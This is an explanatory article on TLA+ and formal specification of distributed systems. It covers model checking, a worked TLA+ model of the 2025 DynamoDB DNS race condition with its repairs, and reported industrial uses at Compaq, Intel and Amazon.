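# Formal methods for distributed systems: the record of TLA+, its slow adoption, and its use with AI-generated code

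## What is a formal specification, and why would a distributed system need one?

A formal specification describes precisely, in mathematics or in a language with mathematical rules, what a system may do and what must be true of it. Engineers write one to find mistakes in a design, ideally before any code exists. TLA+ is one of the better-known languages for writing specifications. Its users mostly work on distributed systems, meaning databases, storage services and other software that runs on several machines at once.

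*Formal specification and verification* (Merz, 2019) traces the computer scientist Leslie Lamport's start in the subject to the early 1970s, when he submitted an algorithm to keep concurrent processes from interfering with each other and it turned out to be wrong. He spent the next two decades on methods for proving such algorithms correct, and developed TLA+ from that work in the early 1990s (Lamport, 2024, *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*). Engineers at Amazon Web Services have used formal specification since 2011 (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015).

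### Two clients and one file

Lamport's *A High-Level View of TLA+* describes a distributed system as a set of processes that run at the same time in different places and usually communicate by sending messages. Any machine can crash or stall while the others keep running, and a message can arrive late or not at all.

Kleppmann's (2016) critique of a locking algorithm called Redlock gives an example small enough to follow by hand. Two client programs update the same file on a storage server by reading it, changing it and writing it back. If both do this at once, one update overwrites the other, so a lock service lets only one client do this at a time. The lock expires after a set period because a client that crashed would otherwise hold it forever.

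Client 1 takes the lock, reads the file and stalls. Programs can stall while their runtime cleans up memory, occasionally for minutes. The lock expires, and client 2 takes it, reads the file and writes a new version. Client 1 then resumes, still acting as the lock's owner, and overwrites client 2's version. No machine has failed, and the lock service has worked correctly. Checking the clock just before writing doesn't prevent this, because the client can stall between the check and the write, or the network can delay the write. GitHub once had packets arrive about 90 seconds late.

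Kleppmann's fix is a fencing token, a number that increases each time a client acquires the lock. Clients send their token with every write, and the storage server rejects a write if it has already processed one with a higher token. When client 1 sends a write with token 33 after client 2 has written with token 34, the server rejects it.

Even with this fix, changing the timing of a single event can cause data loss. Suppose client 2 has taken token 34 and read the file, but has not yet written when client 1 wakes up. The server has processed nothing with token 34, so it accepts client 1's write. Client 2 then writes the version it built from the old file, erasing client 1's update. The server accepts this write too, because the tokens never went backwards. Sending the token with reads as well prevents this, because the server has already recorded 34 when client 1's write arrives and rejects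 it.

### How many orders there are

Wayne, in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, works out the number of orders for three processes that take four steps each. Every process keeps its own steps in sequence, but steps of different processes can mix freely. Twelve steps have 12! arrangements, and dividing by 4! once per process removes those that would shuffle a process's own steps:

12! / (4!)³ = 34,650

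For five processes the same formula gives 20! / (4!)⁵ = 305,540,235,000. Both numbers appear in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences entry *A014608 a(n) = (4n)!/(24^n)*, where the next term, for six processes, is about 3.2 quadrillion. A test rig that tried a million orders per second would need three and a half days for five processes and about a century for six.

A test run covers only the order of events that the machines happen to produce, and on a quiet test network that is likely to be an ordinary one. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) held that multiprocess programs have too many possible sequences to test exhaustively, and expected those that had not been proved correct to fail occasionally for no apparent reason.

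These figures count orders, but different orders often pass through the same states. Vanlightly's *A primer on formal verification and TLA+* shows this with two counters that each go from 0 to 2. The six possible orders pass through only nine distinct states between them. In Wayne's example, if all that matters is how far each process has got, the 34,650 orders pass through only 125 states, and the 305 billion through 3,125. This overlap is a large part of why a computer can search a design exhaustively. There is less overlap when the order affects the result, as it does with the file, because different orders then leave the file with different contents.

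### Models and properties

A specification in TLA+ consists of a model and the properties the model should have. The model has variables, and a state gives a value to each of them. A condition defines the possible starting states, and one or more actions define the steps that can lead from one state to the next. A behaviour of the model is a sequence of states that follows these rules.

The TLA+ Wiki opens with about the smallest example possible, a clock that shows only the hour. Its one variable, hr, starts anywhere from 1 to 12. Its one action amounts to this equation:

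hr' = IF hr = 12 THEN 1 ELSE hr + 1

The prime marks a variable's value after the step, so an action is a statement about the states before and after the step rather than an instruction to a machine.

A model of the file and its lock would need more variables and actions for taking the lock, letting it expire, reading and writing. It would not need an action for the pause, because a stalled client is one that takes no step while others do. Similarly, a late message is one that nobody has received yet. Losing a message and crashing can each be an action. The model would leave out the file format and the programming language because they don't affect the question.

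An invariant is a statement that must be true in every state the model can reach. A good invariant for the file would be that it contains every update the server has accepted. The bad order above breaks this invariant at client 2's write. Another candidate is that at most one client acts as the lock's owner. This fails even in the repaired design, because a stalled client cannot notice that its lock has expired, but the failure is harmless. Somebody has to decide which statement expresses what the system is for, because that choice can't be derived mathematically.

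A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens, and invariants are the most common kind. The rule that accepted tokens never go backwards is also a safety property, but it is not an invariant as it stands because it compares two states. Lamport points out that adding variables to the model can turn any safety property into an invariant.

Safety alone is easy to achieve, since a storage server that rejected every write would never lose an accepted update. Liveness means that something good eventually happens, for example that a client which keeps asking for the lock gets it. Vanlightly notes that no single state can refute a liveness property, because the good thing might still happen later. Checking liveness therefore requires a fairness assumption, roughly that the system does not neglect a possible step forever. Alpern and Schneider (1985) proved in *Defining liveness*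 that every property of a behaviour combines a safety property with a liveness property. Together the two cover every property of a single run, but not properties of many runs taken together. For example, TLA+ cannot express the claim that 99% of behaviours end correctly. According to Lamport, engineers often check only invariants.

### Consensus and Raft

Many systems specified in TLA+ have to solve consensus, which means that several servers must agree on one sequence of decisions even though some of them crash and messages go missing. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) presents Raft, which was designed to be easier to learn than its predecessor, Paxos. Raft uses a leader and a log. It divides time into numbered terms, each of which starts with an election. A server votes for at most one candidate per term, and a winner needs a majority of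 all servers. Any two majorities share at least one server, so a term cannot have two leaders. The leader adds each client's command to its log and sends copies to the other servers. Once a majority has stored an entry from the leader's current term, the entry is committed, meaning that it will survive and every server can execute it. Voters refuse a candidate whose log is behind their own, which keeps committed entries from disappearing when the leader changes. A cluster of five servers can keep working after two fail. Even if bad timing stalls the cluster, the servers will not disagree about committed entries.

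The words "from the leader's current term" are there because an entry from an earlier term can be overwritten even after a majority of servers have stored it. In one such sequence, server 1 leads in term 2, copies an entry to server 2 and crashes. Server 5 wins term 3, puts a different entry in the same slot of its own log, and crashes too. Server 1 returns, wins another election and copies its old entry to server 3, so three of the five servers now hold it. If server 1 crashes again, server 5 can still win, because its last entry has the later term, and it will then overwrite server 1's entry. A tester would be unlikely to try this sequence by chance.

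### Writing, checking, proving and testing

People often use "formal methods" loosely for several activities that establish quite different things.

Writing a specification forces people to make decisions that prose lets them skip. Wayne's example is the requirement that a system should log all messages. This leaves open whether it covers messages that never reach the system, whether each message should be logged exactly once or at least once, and what should happen if the server dies halfway through. Enthusiasts call settling such questions the main benefit of writing a specification, but Wayne concedes that this persuades no one else. The resulting design is clear but may still be wrong.

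A model checker automatically searches the states that a model can reach, within set bounds, for any that violate a property. If it finds one, it prints a counterexample, which lists the steps that lead to that state. *The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an election among three computers. The model has 38 states, and the checker confirms that two leaders never coexist. If a rule change lets a computer vote twice, the checker returns a six-step run that ends with two leaders. If a typo stops the model from doing anything, the safety check still passes. With nine computers, the model has more than a million states. A check that finds no violation covers only the sizes checked, and Merz leaves it to engineering judgement whether that is enough for larger ones.

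A proof can cover systems of every size. It usually relies on an inductive invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves, so nobody has to enumerate states. Inductive invariants are hard to find, and proofs can have gaps. Ongaro and Ousterhout wrote a TLA+ specification of Raft, about 400 lines long, and used a proof tool to establish one of its central properties, but that proof relied on other invariants that no tool had checked. A proof also depends on the model's assumptions, so a theorem about a network that never duplicates messages does not apply to one that does.

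Tests run the actual code with its compiler, operating system and disks, so they catch coding mistakes that a model leaves out. But they run only some of the possible orders of events, so a passing test suite cannot rule out failures in the others. Design errors and coding errors need separate attention. Merz observes that programmers can introduce mistakes while implementing a correct design, whereas an implementation of a flawed design will almost certainly contain the flaw. Checking a TLA+ model or proving properties of it does not establish that the code follows the model.

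The tools divide roughly along the same lines:

| Tool | What people write in it | How it checks |
|---|---|---|
| TLA+ | Designs, as states and actions | Model checkers, mainly TLC; a separate proof checker, TLAPS |
| P | Designs, as state machines that exchange messages | Explores different orders of events |
| Alloy | Designs, as objects and relations | Searches all cases up to a chosen size |
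| Quint | Designs, in TLA+'s logic with a syntax closer to programming | Simulation and model checking |
| Dafny | Programs with their specifications | Automated solver, with hints from the programmer |
| Verus | Rust programs with their specifications | Automated solver, with hints from the programmer |
| Lean | Mathematics and programs, with proofs | Small trusted program that checks each proof |
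| Rocq (formerly Coq) | Mathematics and programs, with proofs | Small trusted program that checks each proof |

The division is more a matter of habit than of principle. An engineer can state a design mathematically in Lean, and TLAPS proves theorems about designs. The more important practical difference from TLA+ is that Dafny and Verus keep the specification, the proof and the program in the same language, so the proof is about the code itself. This can take a lot of work. Wayne estimates that IronFleet, a Microsoft project, needed 3.7 person-years for 5,000 lines of verified Dafny, or about four lines a day.

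## How does TLA+ find a design error?

Kleppmann's stalled client caused damage by acting on a permission that had expired during the stall. A race of the same kind took down DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, on the night of 19 October 2025. That race can be written in about twenty lines of TLA+.

### The DynamoDB outage

Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns its name into a machine's address. Without an address, they cannot connect. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how Amazon keeps its DNS records current. A component called the Planner regularly produces a new plan, which lists the load balancers that should receive traffic and the share each should get. Three Enactors, each in a different availability zone, pick up the latest plan and write it to Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. All three do the same work, so updates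 continue if one fails. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that it is newer than the last one applied. After applying it, the Enactor deletes plans that are much older.

That night one Enactor fell far behind. The Planner kept producing plans, and a second Enactor applied the newest of them and began to clean up. Just then the first Enactor wrote its old plan over the new one, relying on a check that was long out of date. The clean-up deleted the old plan because that plan was many generations behind the one the second Enactor had applied. This left the record for DynamoDB in Northern Virginia empty. Customers there could not open new connections for nearly three hours, and resulting failures in other Amazon services lasted into the following afternoon.

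Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team later explained the race in a conference talk, which Kazuya published as an automatic transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The Enactors use a lock to take turns, and the slow one had failed to get it several times in a row, waiting between attempts. Howard also explained why the outage lasted. A new plan would normally have replaced the empty record quickly, but each update also had to set a second record, kept for rollbacks, to the previously active plan. That plan no longer existed, and the code could not handle this, so every update failed until operators stepped in.

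Howard said in the talk that Amazon had no formal model of this component before the outage, though the team had many models of other parts of DynamoDB. Afterwards the team wrote one in TLA+ with the help of Amazon Q, an AI assistant, to validate its fix. The original design was correct, but the code had drifted from it in small details. Howard therefore doubted that an early model would have helped. Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) says more firmly that there was no race to find at design time. To catch this one, the team would have had to keep the model up to date with the code.

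Before Howard's talk, two outsiders had reconstructed the race from the written summary. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, modeled one Planner and two Enactors in the Spin model checker. Spin had stored 23,201 states when it reported a violation. Demirbas (2025), in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, asked ChatGPT to translate Younas's model into TLA+. The translation combined all of an Enactor's work into one indivisible step, and the race disappeared. It came back once Demirbas split the work into separate steps for receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up.

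### The race in TLA+

The model below also gives each Enactor three steps. It is an illustration based on Amazon's public account. It is simpler than either published model and unrelated to the one Amazon wrote.

```
EXTENDS Naturals
CONSTANTS Enactors, MaxPlan
VARIABLES latest, live, deleted, held, step

Init == /\ latest = 1 /\ live = 1 /\ deleted = {}
        /\ held = [e \in Enactors |-> 1]
        /\ step = [e \in Enactors |-> "check"]

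Publish == /\ latest < MaxPlan /\ latest' = latest + 1
           /\ UNCHANGED <<live, deleted, held, step>>

Check(e) == /\ step[e] = "check" /\ latest > live
            /\ held' = [held EXCEPT ![e] = latest]
            /\ step' = [step EXCEPT ![e] = "apply"]
            /\ UNCHANGED <<latest, live, deleted>>

Apply(e) == /\ step[e] = "apply"
            /\ live' = IF held[e] \in deleted THEN live ELSE held[e]
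            /\ step' = [step EXCEPT ![e] = "clean"]
            /\ UNCHANGED <<latest, deleted, held>>

Clean(e) == /\ step[e] = "clean"
            /\ deleted' = deleted \cup (1..(held[e] - 1))
            /\ step' = [step EXCEPT ![e] = "check"]
            /\ UNCHANGED <<latest, live, held>>

Next == Publish \/ (\E e \in Enactors : Check(e) \/ Apply(e) \/ Clean(e))

NeverEmpty == live \notin deleted
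```

The specification represents plans as numbers. `latest` is the newest plan, `live` is the plan the DNS record points to, and `deleted` is the set of plans that clean-ups have removed. For each Enactor, `held` is the plan it is working on and `step` is its next action. The record is empty exactly when it points to a deleted plan, so the invariant `NeverEmpty` requires that `live` is not in `deleted`.

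| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `==` | is defined as |
| `=` | equals |
| `/\` and `\/` | and; or |
| `'` | marks a variable's value after the step |
| `\in` and `\notin` | is a member of; is not a member of |
| `{}` | the empty set |
| `1..n` | the set of whole numbers from 1 to n |
| `\cup` | the union of two sets |
| `\E e \in S : P` | P is true for at least one e in S |
| `<<a, b>>` | the ordered list of a and b |

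`EXTENDS Naturals` brings in ordinary arithmetic. `CONSTANTS` names the values that stay fixed during a run, and `VARIABLES` names those that can change. The expression `[e \in Enactors |-> 1]` is a function, which a programmer can think of as a lookup table that gives every Enactor the value 1. `held[e]` looks up one entry, and `[held EXCEPT ![e] = latest]` is the same table with that entry replaced by `latest`.

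Lines without a prime are conditions. `Check(e)` can happen only if Enactor e is ready to check and a plan newer than the live one exists. The primed lines relate the new values to the old ones. `UNCHANGED` lists the variables that keep their values, because a variable that an action left out could take any value. `Next` joins the actions with "or". It contains no schedule and no probabilities, so a delayed Enactor, like the stalled client, needs no action of its own.

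The model's clean-up deletes every older plan, whereas Amazon's real system keeps recent ones. This simplification matters later.

### A counterexample and two repairs

With two Enactors, A and B, and `MaxPlan` set to 3, this behaviour breaks the invariant:

| State | Action | latest | live | Enactor A | Enactor B | deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start) | 1 | 1 | ready to check | ready to check | none |
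| 2 | Publish | 2 | 1 | ready to check | ready to check | none |
| 3 | Check(A) | 2 | 1 | about to apply 2 | ready to check | none |
| 4 | Publish | 3 | 1 | about to apply 2 | ready to check | none |
| 5 | Check(B) | 3 | 1 | about to apply 2 | about to apply 3 | none |
| 6 | Apply(B) | 3 | 3 | about to apply 2 | about to clean up | none |
| 7 | Apply(A) | 3 | 2 | about to clean up | about to clean up | none |
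| 8 | Clean(B) | 3 | 2 | about to clean up | ready to check | 1, 2 |

In state 8 the record points to plan 2, which B has just deleted.

The shortest behaviour that breaks the invariant has seven steps. A clean-up removes the live plan only if one Enactor has applied a plan and another has then replaced it with an older one. The older plan must be at least number 2, because plan 1 is live at the start and Enactors pick up only plans newer than the live one. The newer plan must then be at least number 3. So the behaviour needs two publications, two checks, two applications and one clean-up.

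One repair is to compare the plans again at the moment of writing. It changes a single line of `Apply`:

```
/\ live' = IF held[e] > live THEN held[e] ELSE live
```

Everything up to state 6 can still happen. When A then tries to apply plan 2, plan 3 stays live, and B's clean-up deletes two plans that nobody is using. Every other order of events is also safe, because the live plan's number can now never go down. By the time an Enactor cleans up, the live plan is at least as new as the plan that Enactor was working on, so the clean-up removes only plans older than the live one. This argument holds for any number of Enactors and plans, and it is a small example of the inductive invariants that proofs rely on.

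Like the fencing token, the repair makes the comparison together with the write. It assumes that the real system can do both in one indivisible step. Route 53 offers something close to this. According to Kazuya's transcript, it applies each batch of changes completely or not at all, and the Enactors already began each batch with a test that they still held the lock.

Another repair leaves `Apply` alone and has the clean-up spare whatever plan is live:

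```
/\ deleted' = deleted \cup ((1..(held[e] - 1)) \ {live})
```

The backslash removes the live plan from the set. This version also satisfies `NeverEmpty`, but A can still put customers back on plan 2 until some Enactor applies plan 3 again. Whether that is a fault depends on what the system is for. Howard said the team had considered that an older plan might briefly replace a newer one, and was comfortable with it. Nobody had expected a plan as old as this one. Younas chose a third repair, which was to make the problematic statements atomic.

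### How TLC searches

TLC, the main TLA+ model checker, finds such a behaviour by generating states one after another. The original account of it is by Yu, Manolios and Lamport (1999), in *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications*. TLC keeps a store of all the states it has seen and a queue of those whose successors it has not yet worked out. It first puts every possible starting state into both, after checking the invariants on it. Then it repeats the following:

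1. Take the state at the front of the queue and work out every state that one action can lead to.
2. Skip any of these that are already in the store.
3. Check the invariants on each new state. If one fails, stop and print the behaviour that led there.
4. Otherwise add the new state to the store, with a pointer to the state it came from, and put it at the back of the queue.

In the DNS model, only one action is possible at the start because no Enactor has a newer plan to pick up, so TLC generates only state 2. From state 2, TLC generates three more states, because the Planner can publish plan 3, Enactor A can pick up plan 2, or Enactor B can. TLC continues outwards until the queue is empty or an invariant fails.

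TLC adds new states to the back of the queue, so it explores every state one step from the start before any state two steps away, and so on. This is called breadth-first search. No violation is closer to the start than the first one TLC finds, so following the pointers back from it gives a shortest counterexample. This is easier for an engineer to read because it contains no unnecessary steps. Yu and colleagues guarantee a shortest counterexample only if TLC runs on a single thread. With several threads, one can get ahead of the others and report a longer behaviour first.

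With its standard settings, TLC would stop before reaching the race in this model, because it also reports a deadlock whenever it finds a state from which no action is possible. Here that happens after five steps: the Planner publishes plans 2 and 3, and then A picks up plan 3, applies it and cleans up. The model runs out of plans there only because `MaxPlan` is 3, so an engineer would switch off the deadlock check and run TLC again.

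To save memory, the store holds a 64-bit fingerprint of each state instead of the state itself. Very rarely, two different states share a fingerprint, and TLC then skips the second one and perhaps the states that follow from it. The TLA+ Toolbox's *TLC Options Page* says that TLC prints an estimate of this risk after each run, and suggests repeating the run with a different fingerprint function if the estimate is worryingly high.

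### State explosion and what a clean run leaves open

The number of states grows very quickly with the size of the model. In the DNS model with three plans, an Enactor can be at any of three steps and hold any of three plans, so each additional Enactor multiplies the possible combinations by nine. Many of those combinations are unreachable, but the number of reachable states grows in a similar way. Helwer (2026), in *The changing role of finite-state model checking*, writes that going from three nodes to five typically makes a distributed system too large to check.

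The number of steps between states also affects how long TLC takes. Vanlightly wrote a clock model with 86,400 states, one for each second of the day, which TLC searched in four seconds. A variant in which the clock can jump to any later time has the same number of states but 3.7 billion steps between them, and TLC needed 40 minutes with eight threads.

Engineers keep the search manageable mainly by making the model small. `MaxPlan` limits the number of plans; without it, the Planner would keep producing them and TLC would never finish. But such limits can hide an error. With `MaxPlan` at 2, the faulty DNS design passes a complete search, because the race needs a third plan. With only one Enactor, it passes for any number of plans. If the clean-up spares the four plans just before the one its Enactor applied, which is closer to what Amazon's does, the shortest counterexample needs seven plans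 and eleven steps, so a search limited to six plans misses the error. Howard's remark that nobody had imagined such an old plan shows how easily a team could choose a limit that low.

Some errors appear only in instances too large to search exhaustively. In *Specifying and Verifying Systems With TLA+*, Lamport, Matthews and colleagues (2002) describe a bug they found while trying to write a proof by hand for a protocol that keeps several processors' copies of memory consistent. The simplest behaviour that showed the bug involved four processors, two memory locations and more than 15 messages, and they judged that such an instance would have too many states for an exhaustive search. For a later protocol of the same kind, the largest instances they could check had three processors and about 12 million states. Hardware and tools have improved since then, and Vanlightly writes that searches of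 billions or even trillions of states are common for distributed systems, though they can take days.

Symmetry reduces this work. A and B follow the same rules in the DNS model, so a state in which A holds plan 2 and B holds plan 3 can lead to the same errors as the state with the plans swapped. If the engineer declares the Enactors interchangeable, TLC explores only one state from each group of states that differ only by such swaps. A group can have up to two states with two Enactors and up to 120 with five. In *An introduction to symmetry in TLA+*, Vanlightly (2024) shows that this reduces the two-counter model from nine states to six. The technique is safe for checking invariants but not liveness. According to TLC's documentation, quoted by Jay P. on the TLA+ mailing list, using it to check liveness can hide real errors and produce false ones.

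When even this is not enough, TLC can generate random behaviours of a large instance instead of searching a small one completely. Lamport and colleagues did this for a protocol that seemed to need at least four processors to show any interesting behaviour. A random search can find errors, but it never covers everything.

The more important way to shrink a model is abstraction, which means leaving things out. The DNS model has no load balancers, no lock and only one DNS name. It treats writing a plan as one step, which is reasonable for a single name because Route 53 applies each batch of changes as a whole. The atomic Enactor in Demirbas's first translation was also an abstraction, but it removed the gap between checking and writing that caused the outage. In general, an action should not combine steps if another process can intervene between them.

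Because the model leaves out the rollback record, the outage repairs itself in the model. Plan 3 still exists in state 8 and is newer than plan 2, so B can pick it up and refill the empty record. In reality, the rollback record prevented this. Someone who studied only the model would find the race but expect it to cause a brief interruption.

So a clean run covers only what the model includes, at the size checked, and only if TLC works correctly. In *Possible TLC soundness bug when checking temporal properties*, Kuppe (2024) confirmed a fault that could affect the checking of temporal properties with several threads. Kuppe thought users were very unlikely to run into it, but advised using a single thread until a fix was ready.

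### Temporal operators and fairness

An invariant concerns one state at a time. For statements about whole behaviours, TLA+ has temporal operators, which Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, explains in ordinary keyboard notation:

| Formula | Meaning | Example from the DNS model |
|---|---|---|
| `[]P` | P is true now and in every later state | `[](live \notin deleted)` |
| `<>P` | P is true now or in some later state | `<>(live = 3)` |
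| `[]<>P` | P is true again and again, without end | `[]<>(step[A] = "check")` |
| `<>[]P` | P becomes true at some point and stays true | `<>[](live = MaxPlan)` |
| `P ~> Q` | whenever P is true, Q is true then or later | `(live \in deleted) ~> (live \notin deleted)` |

The last example requires that an empty record always gets filled again, which Amazon's rollback record prevented. Properties can also contain primes, as in `[][live' >= live]_live`, which means that the live plan never goes back to an older one. The first repair satisfies this property but the second does not, so an engineer who cares about the difference can use TLC to check it.

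The whole model is also a temporal formula:

`Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars`

Here `vars` is the list of all five variables. The formula is true of a behaviour if the behaviour starts in a state allowed by `Init` and every step either follows `Next` or leaves all the variables unchanged. Steps that leave them all unchanged are called stuttering steps. They allow for changes elsewhere in the world while this system stays the same.

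They also allow the system to do nothing for ever. This doesn't affect invariants, but it makes every interesting liveness property fail. Even with the repair, `<>(live = 3)` fails, because the system may never take a step. A fairness condition excludes such behaviours. Weak fairness for an action, written `WF_vars(A)`, requires that if the action stays possible from some point on, it eventually happens. If the Planner's action and each Enactor's steps are weakly fair, plan 3 eventually goes live in the repaired model.

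Sometimes weak fairness is too weak. The lock that the Enactors compete for is an example, and a model of it needs one variable and two actions:

```
Take(e)    == lock = "free" /\ lock' = e
Release(e) == lock = e /\ lock' = "free"
```

Suppose A should eventually get the lock, written `<>(lock = A)`, and `Take(A)` is weakly fair. B could still take and release the lock for ever without A getting it. Weak fairness allows this because it only requires `Take(A)` to happen if it stays possible, and `Take(A)` becomes impossible each time B takes the lock.

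Strong fairness, written `SF_vars(A)`, requires an action to happen if it becomes possible again and again, even with interruptions. This rules out B's monopoly, as long as `Release(B)` is weakly fair so that B cannot keep the lock forever. TLC reports a liveness failure such as B's monopoly as a path into a loop, since an endless behaviour with finitely many states has to revisit a state. It finds the loop by looking for groups of states that can all reach one another, as slides by Kuppe (2023) describe.

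A fairness condition is an assumption about the real system, so engineers have to make sure the system satisfies it. In the outage, one Enactor repeatedly failed to get the lock. Waiting and retrying makes a long run of failures unlikely but doesn't limit its length. Strong fairness doesn't limit it either, because it guarantees only that A gets the lock eventually, which could be after a thousand newer plans. The DNS design therefore has to be safe however late an Enactor is. Both repairs achieve this because neither depends on timing.

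### Refinement

TLA+ uses the same kind of formula for a detailed design and for a short statement of what the design is supposed to achieve. Checking one against the other is called refinement. For the DNS system, a very short specification could describe only what customers notice, which is a record that starts at plan 1 and changes only to newer plans:

`record = 1 /\ [][record' > record]_record`

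To compare the designs, the engineer maps `live` in the detailed model to `record` in the short specification. In the repaired design, publishing, checking and cleaning up leave `live` unchanged, so they count as stuttering steps in the short specification. Applying a plan either raises `live` or leaves it unchanged. The short specification therefore allows every behaviour of the repaired design. The faulty design fails at state 7, when `live` drops from 3 to 2, one step before the record becomes empty.

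The detailed specification logically implies the abstract one. TLC can check the safety part of this implication by testing whether every step of the detailed specification is either allowed by the abstract one or a stuttering step, which leaves the abstract specification's variables unchanged. In 1999, Yu and colleagues ranked this check second in importance, after checking invariants.

Refinement is most useful when the abstract specification already exists and other people depend on it. The processors that Lamport and colleagues studied had to follow a published memory model, which defines what programmers will see when several processors share memory. They found two ways in which the protocol did not implement the memory model. One was the bug that needed four processors. In the other case, they concluded that the memory model was wrong, and its owners changed it.

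### Symbolic search with Apalache

Apalache, another model checker for TLA+, does not generate states one by one. It writes a single formula that describes all behaviours of up to k steps and asks a solver whether any of them breaks the invariant. If v₀ to vₖ are copies of the variables, one for each point in the behaviour, Apalache's *Running the Tool* gives the formula as:

Init(v₀) ∧ Next(v₀, v₁) ∧ … ∧ Next(vₖ₋₁, vₖ) ∧ (¬Inv(v₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬Inv(vₖ))

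Any values that make this true are a counterexample. The solver reasons about ranges of values without listing them, so Apalache handles large numbers better than TLC does. However, it checks behaviours only up to a set length, which is 10 steps by default. That is enough to find the seven-step race in the DNS model, but not the eleven-step version, in which the clean-up spares four plans. TLC would find that version if given seven plans. Apalache can also check inductive invariants, which cover behaviours of any length, but TLA+'s *Apalache Symbolic Model Checker* describes its support for liveness as experimental.

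Helwer considers state-by-state search technically obsolete since the mid-1990s, when symbolic methods began to handle far larger models. Yu and colleagues had reason to disagree in 1999, because listing states seemed to work at least as well for systems whose parts run at their own pace. Helwer says people still use TLC because they can understand it. When a search takes too long, an engineer can estimate the number of states and reduce the model. With a solver, a small change to a formula can turn a check that took under a second into one that never finishes.

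## What has formal specification found in industrial systems?

Chip designers were the first to use TLA+ in industry. An error in a finished chip is expensive to correct, so they had a strong reason to look for mistakes before building anything. Their results later encouraged engineers at Amazon to try TLA+, and most published cases since then come from cloud services and databases.

### Processors at Compaq and Intel

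Researchers at Digital Equipment Corporation found the bug that needed four processors, described above, in a 1996–97 project to check the memory (cache-coherence) protocol of a computer built around the Alpha EV6 chip. *TLA+ Verification of Cache-Coherence Protocols* (Akhiani, Doligez et al., 1999) describes the effort involved. The researchers started from about 20 documents, which often used different names for the same object. Three people took three months to write a specification of about 1,900 lines. Four people then spent seven person-months on proofs of two parts of an invariant. They finished one proof and stopped halfway through the other because they thought they were unlikely to find another error.

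The whole project took more than two person-years. The researchers had expected dozens of errors but found only one wrong table entry and the mismatch that led to a change in the official memory model. They attributed the small number to the designers' skill and to their own late start, about two years into the design, when the easy bugs were apparently already gone.

For the next chip, the EV7, a fairly junior engineer wrote the specification after about eight hours of teaching, and TLC was ready in time to check it. *Checking Cache-Coherence Protocols with TLA+* (Joshi, Lamport and colleagues, 2003) reports about 70 errors. Most were errors in the specification, caused by ambiguous English in the design documents. Only five were errors in the implementation. TLC found one of these directly, and engineers found the other four by feeding TLC's counterexamples into their simulator of the chip.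 In an interim count of 66 errors, Akhiani and colleagues classed 37 as typos and other simple slips.

Some of the Alpha engineers moved to Intel and made TLA+ part of the design process there. *TLA+ Use at Intel* (Batson and Lamport, 2003) gives a timetable for one new protocol. The engineers spent two months at the whiteboard, two months writing the specification, about a week correcting typos and similar mistakes, and four more weeks running TLC and fixing the bugs it found.

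A later Intel project comes closer to measuring the effect of formal specification. Lamport's *Industrial Use of TLA⁺* quotes a 2008 paper by Robert Beers, whose team checked a new protocol and parts of the chip before other engineers wrote the detailed hardware code. A design lead credited the team with finding hundreds of bugs. The lead's part of the chip had the fewest bugs per line of hardware code, even though it was new. In the areas the team had checked, engineers found only one design bug in the finished silicon. The team had missed it because they accepted an unfounded claim that the affected logic would never interact with certain protocols.

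### Amazon's first ten systems

Chris Newcombe, an engineer at Amazon, was unhappy with the bugs that remained in distributed systems he had designed and reviewed. He did not consider formal methods at first, because they were commonly thought to suit only tiny problems. He reconsidered when the researcher Pamela Zave used Alloy to find serious bugs in Chord, a well-known protocol from MIT. Newcombe tried Alloy, found that it could not express some of the data structures Amazon needed, and moved on to TLA+. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) reports that his colleagues had almost no time for TLA+ until they had a reason to use it on DynamoDB.

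Tim Rath designed the parts of DynamoDB that copy data between data centres and recover from failures. He tested the code under heavy load for long periods and on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages. He also wrote detailed informal proofs and found several bugs that way. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a specification in a couple of weeks. TLC, running on ten machines, found that a particular sequence of failures and recoveries could lose data. The shortest counterexample had 35 steps, compared with seven for the DNS race in the previous section. Reviews and tests had missed this bug, and Rath was convinced that more reviews and tests would not have found it. TLC later found two further bugs in other algorithms, both serious.

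*Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (2014), an earlier version of the paper, lists results for some of the more complex systems. Several specifications are written in PlusCal, which is closer to ordinary programming and is automatically translated into TLA+. The line counts exclude comments.

| System | Component | Lines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 (file storage) | Fault-tolerant network algorithm | 804 (PlusCal) | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
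| S3 | Background redistribution of data | 645 (PlusCal) | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB (database) | Replication and group membership | 939 (TLA+) | 3 bugs, some needing 35 steps |
| EBS (disk storage) | Volume management | 102 (PlusCal) | 3 bugs |
| Internal lock manager | Lock-free data structure | 223 (PlusCal) | More confidence, but missed a liveness bug |
| Internal lock manager | Replication and reconfiguration | 318 (TLA+) | 1 bug, and confirmed an aggressive optimisation |

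The six specifications total about 3,000 lines and found ten bugs, not counting those in later fixes and optimisations. At least one of the ten seems to have been known already. Bogdan Munteanu wrote his first specification for an algorithm with a bug that several reviews had missed and that surfaced only after months of testing. He spent two weeks learning TLA+ and writing the specification, and TLC then found the bug in seconds. When he added the fix his team had already designed and reviewed, TLC showed that the problem could still occur in a different order of events. The liveness bug in the lock manager went undetected because nobody had checked liveness.

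By 2015, seven Amazon teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems, and Newcombe and colleagues reported that it had helped in every one. Engineers from entry level to the most senior had learned it from scratch and got useful results in two to three weeks, some in their evenings and weekends. To win over colleagues, the early users called it "exhaustively testable pseudo-code" and at first avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof".

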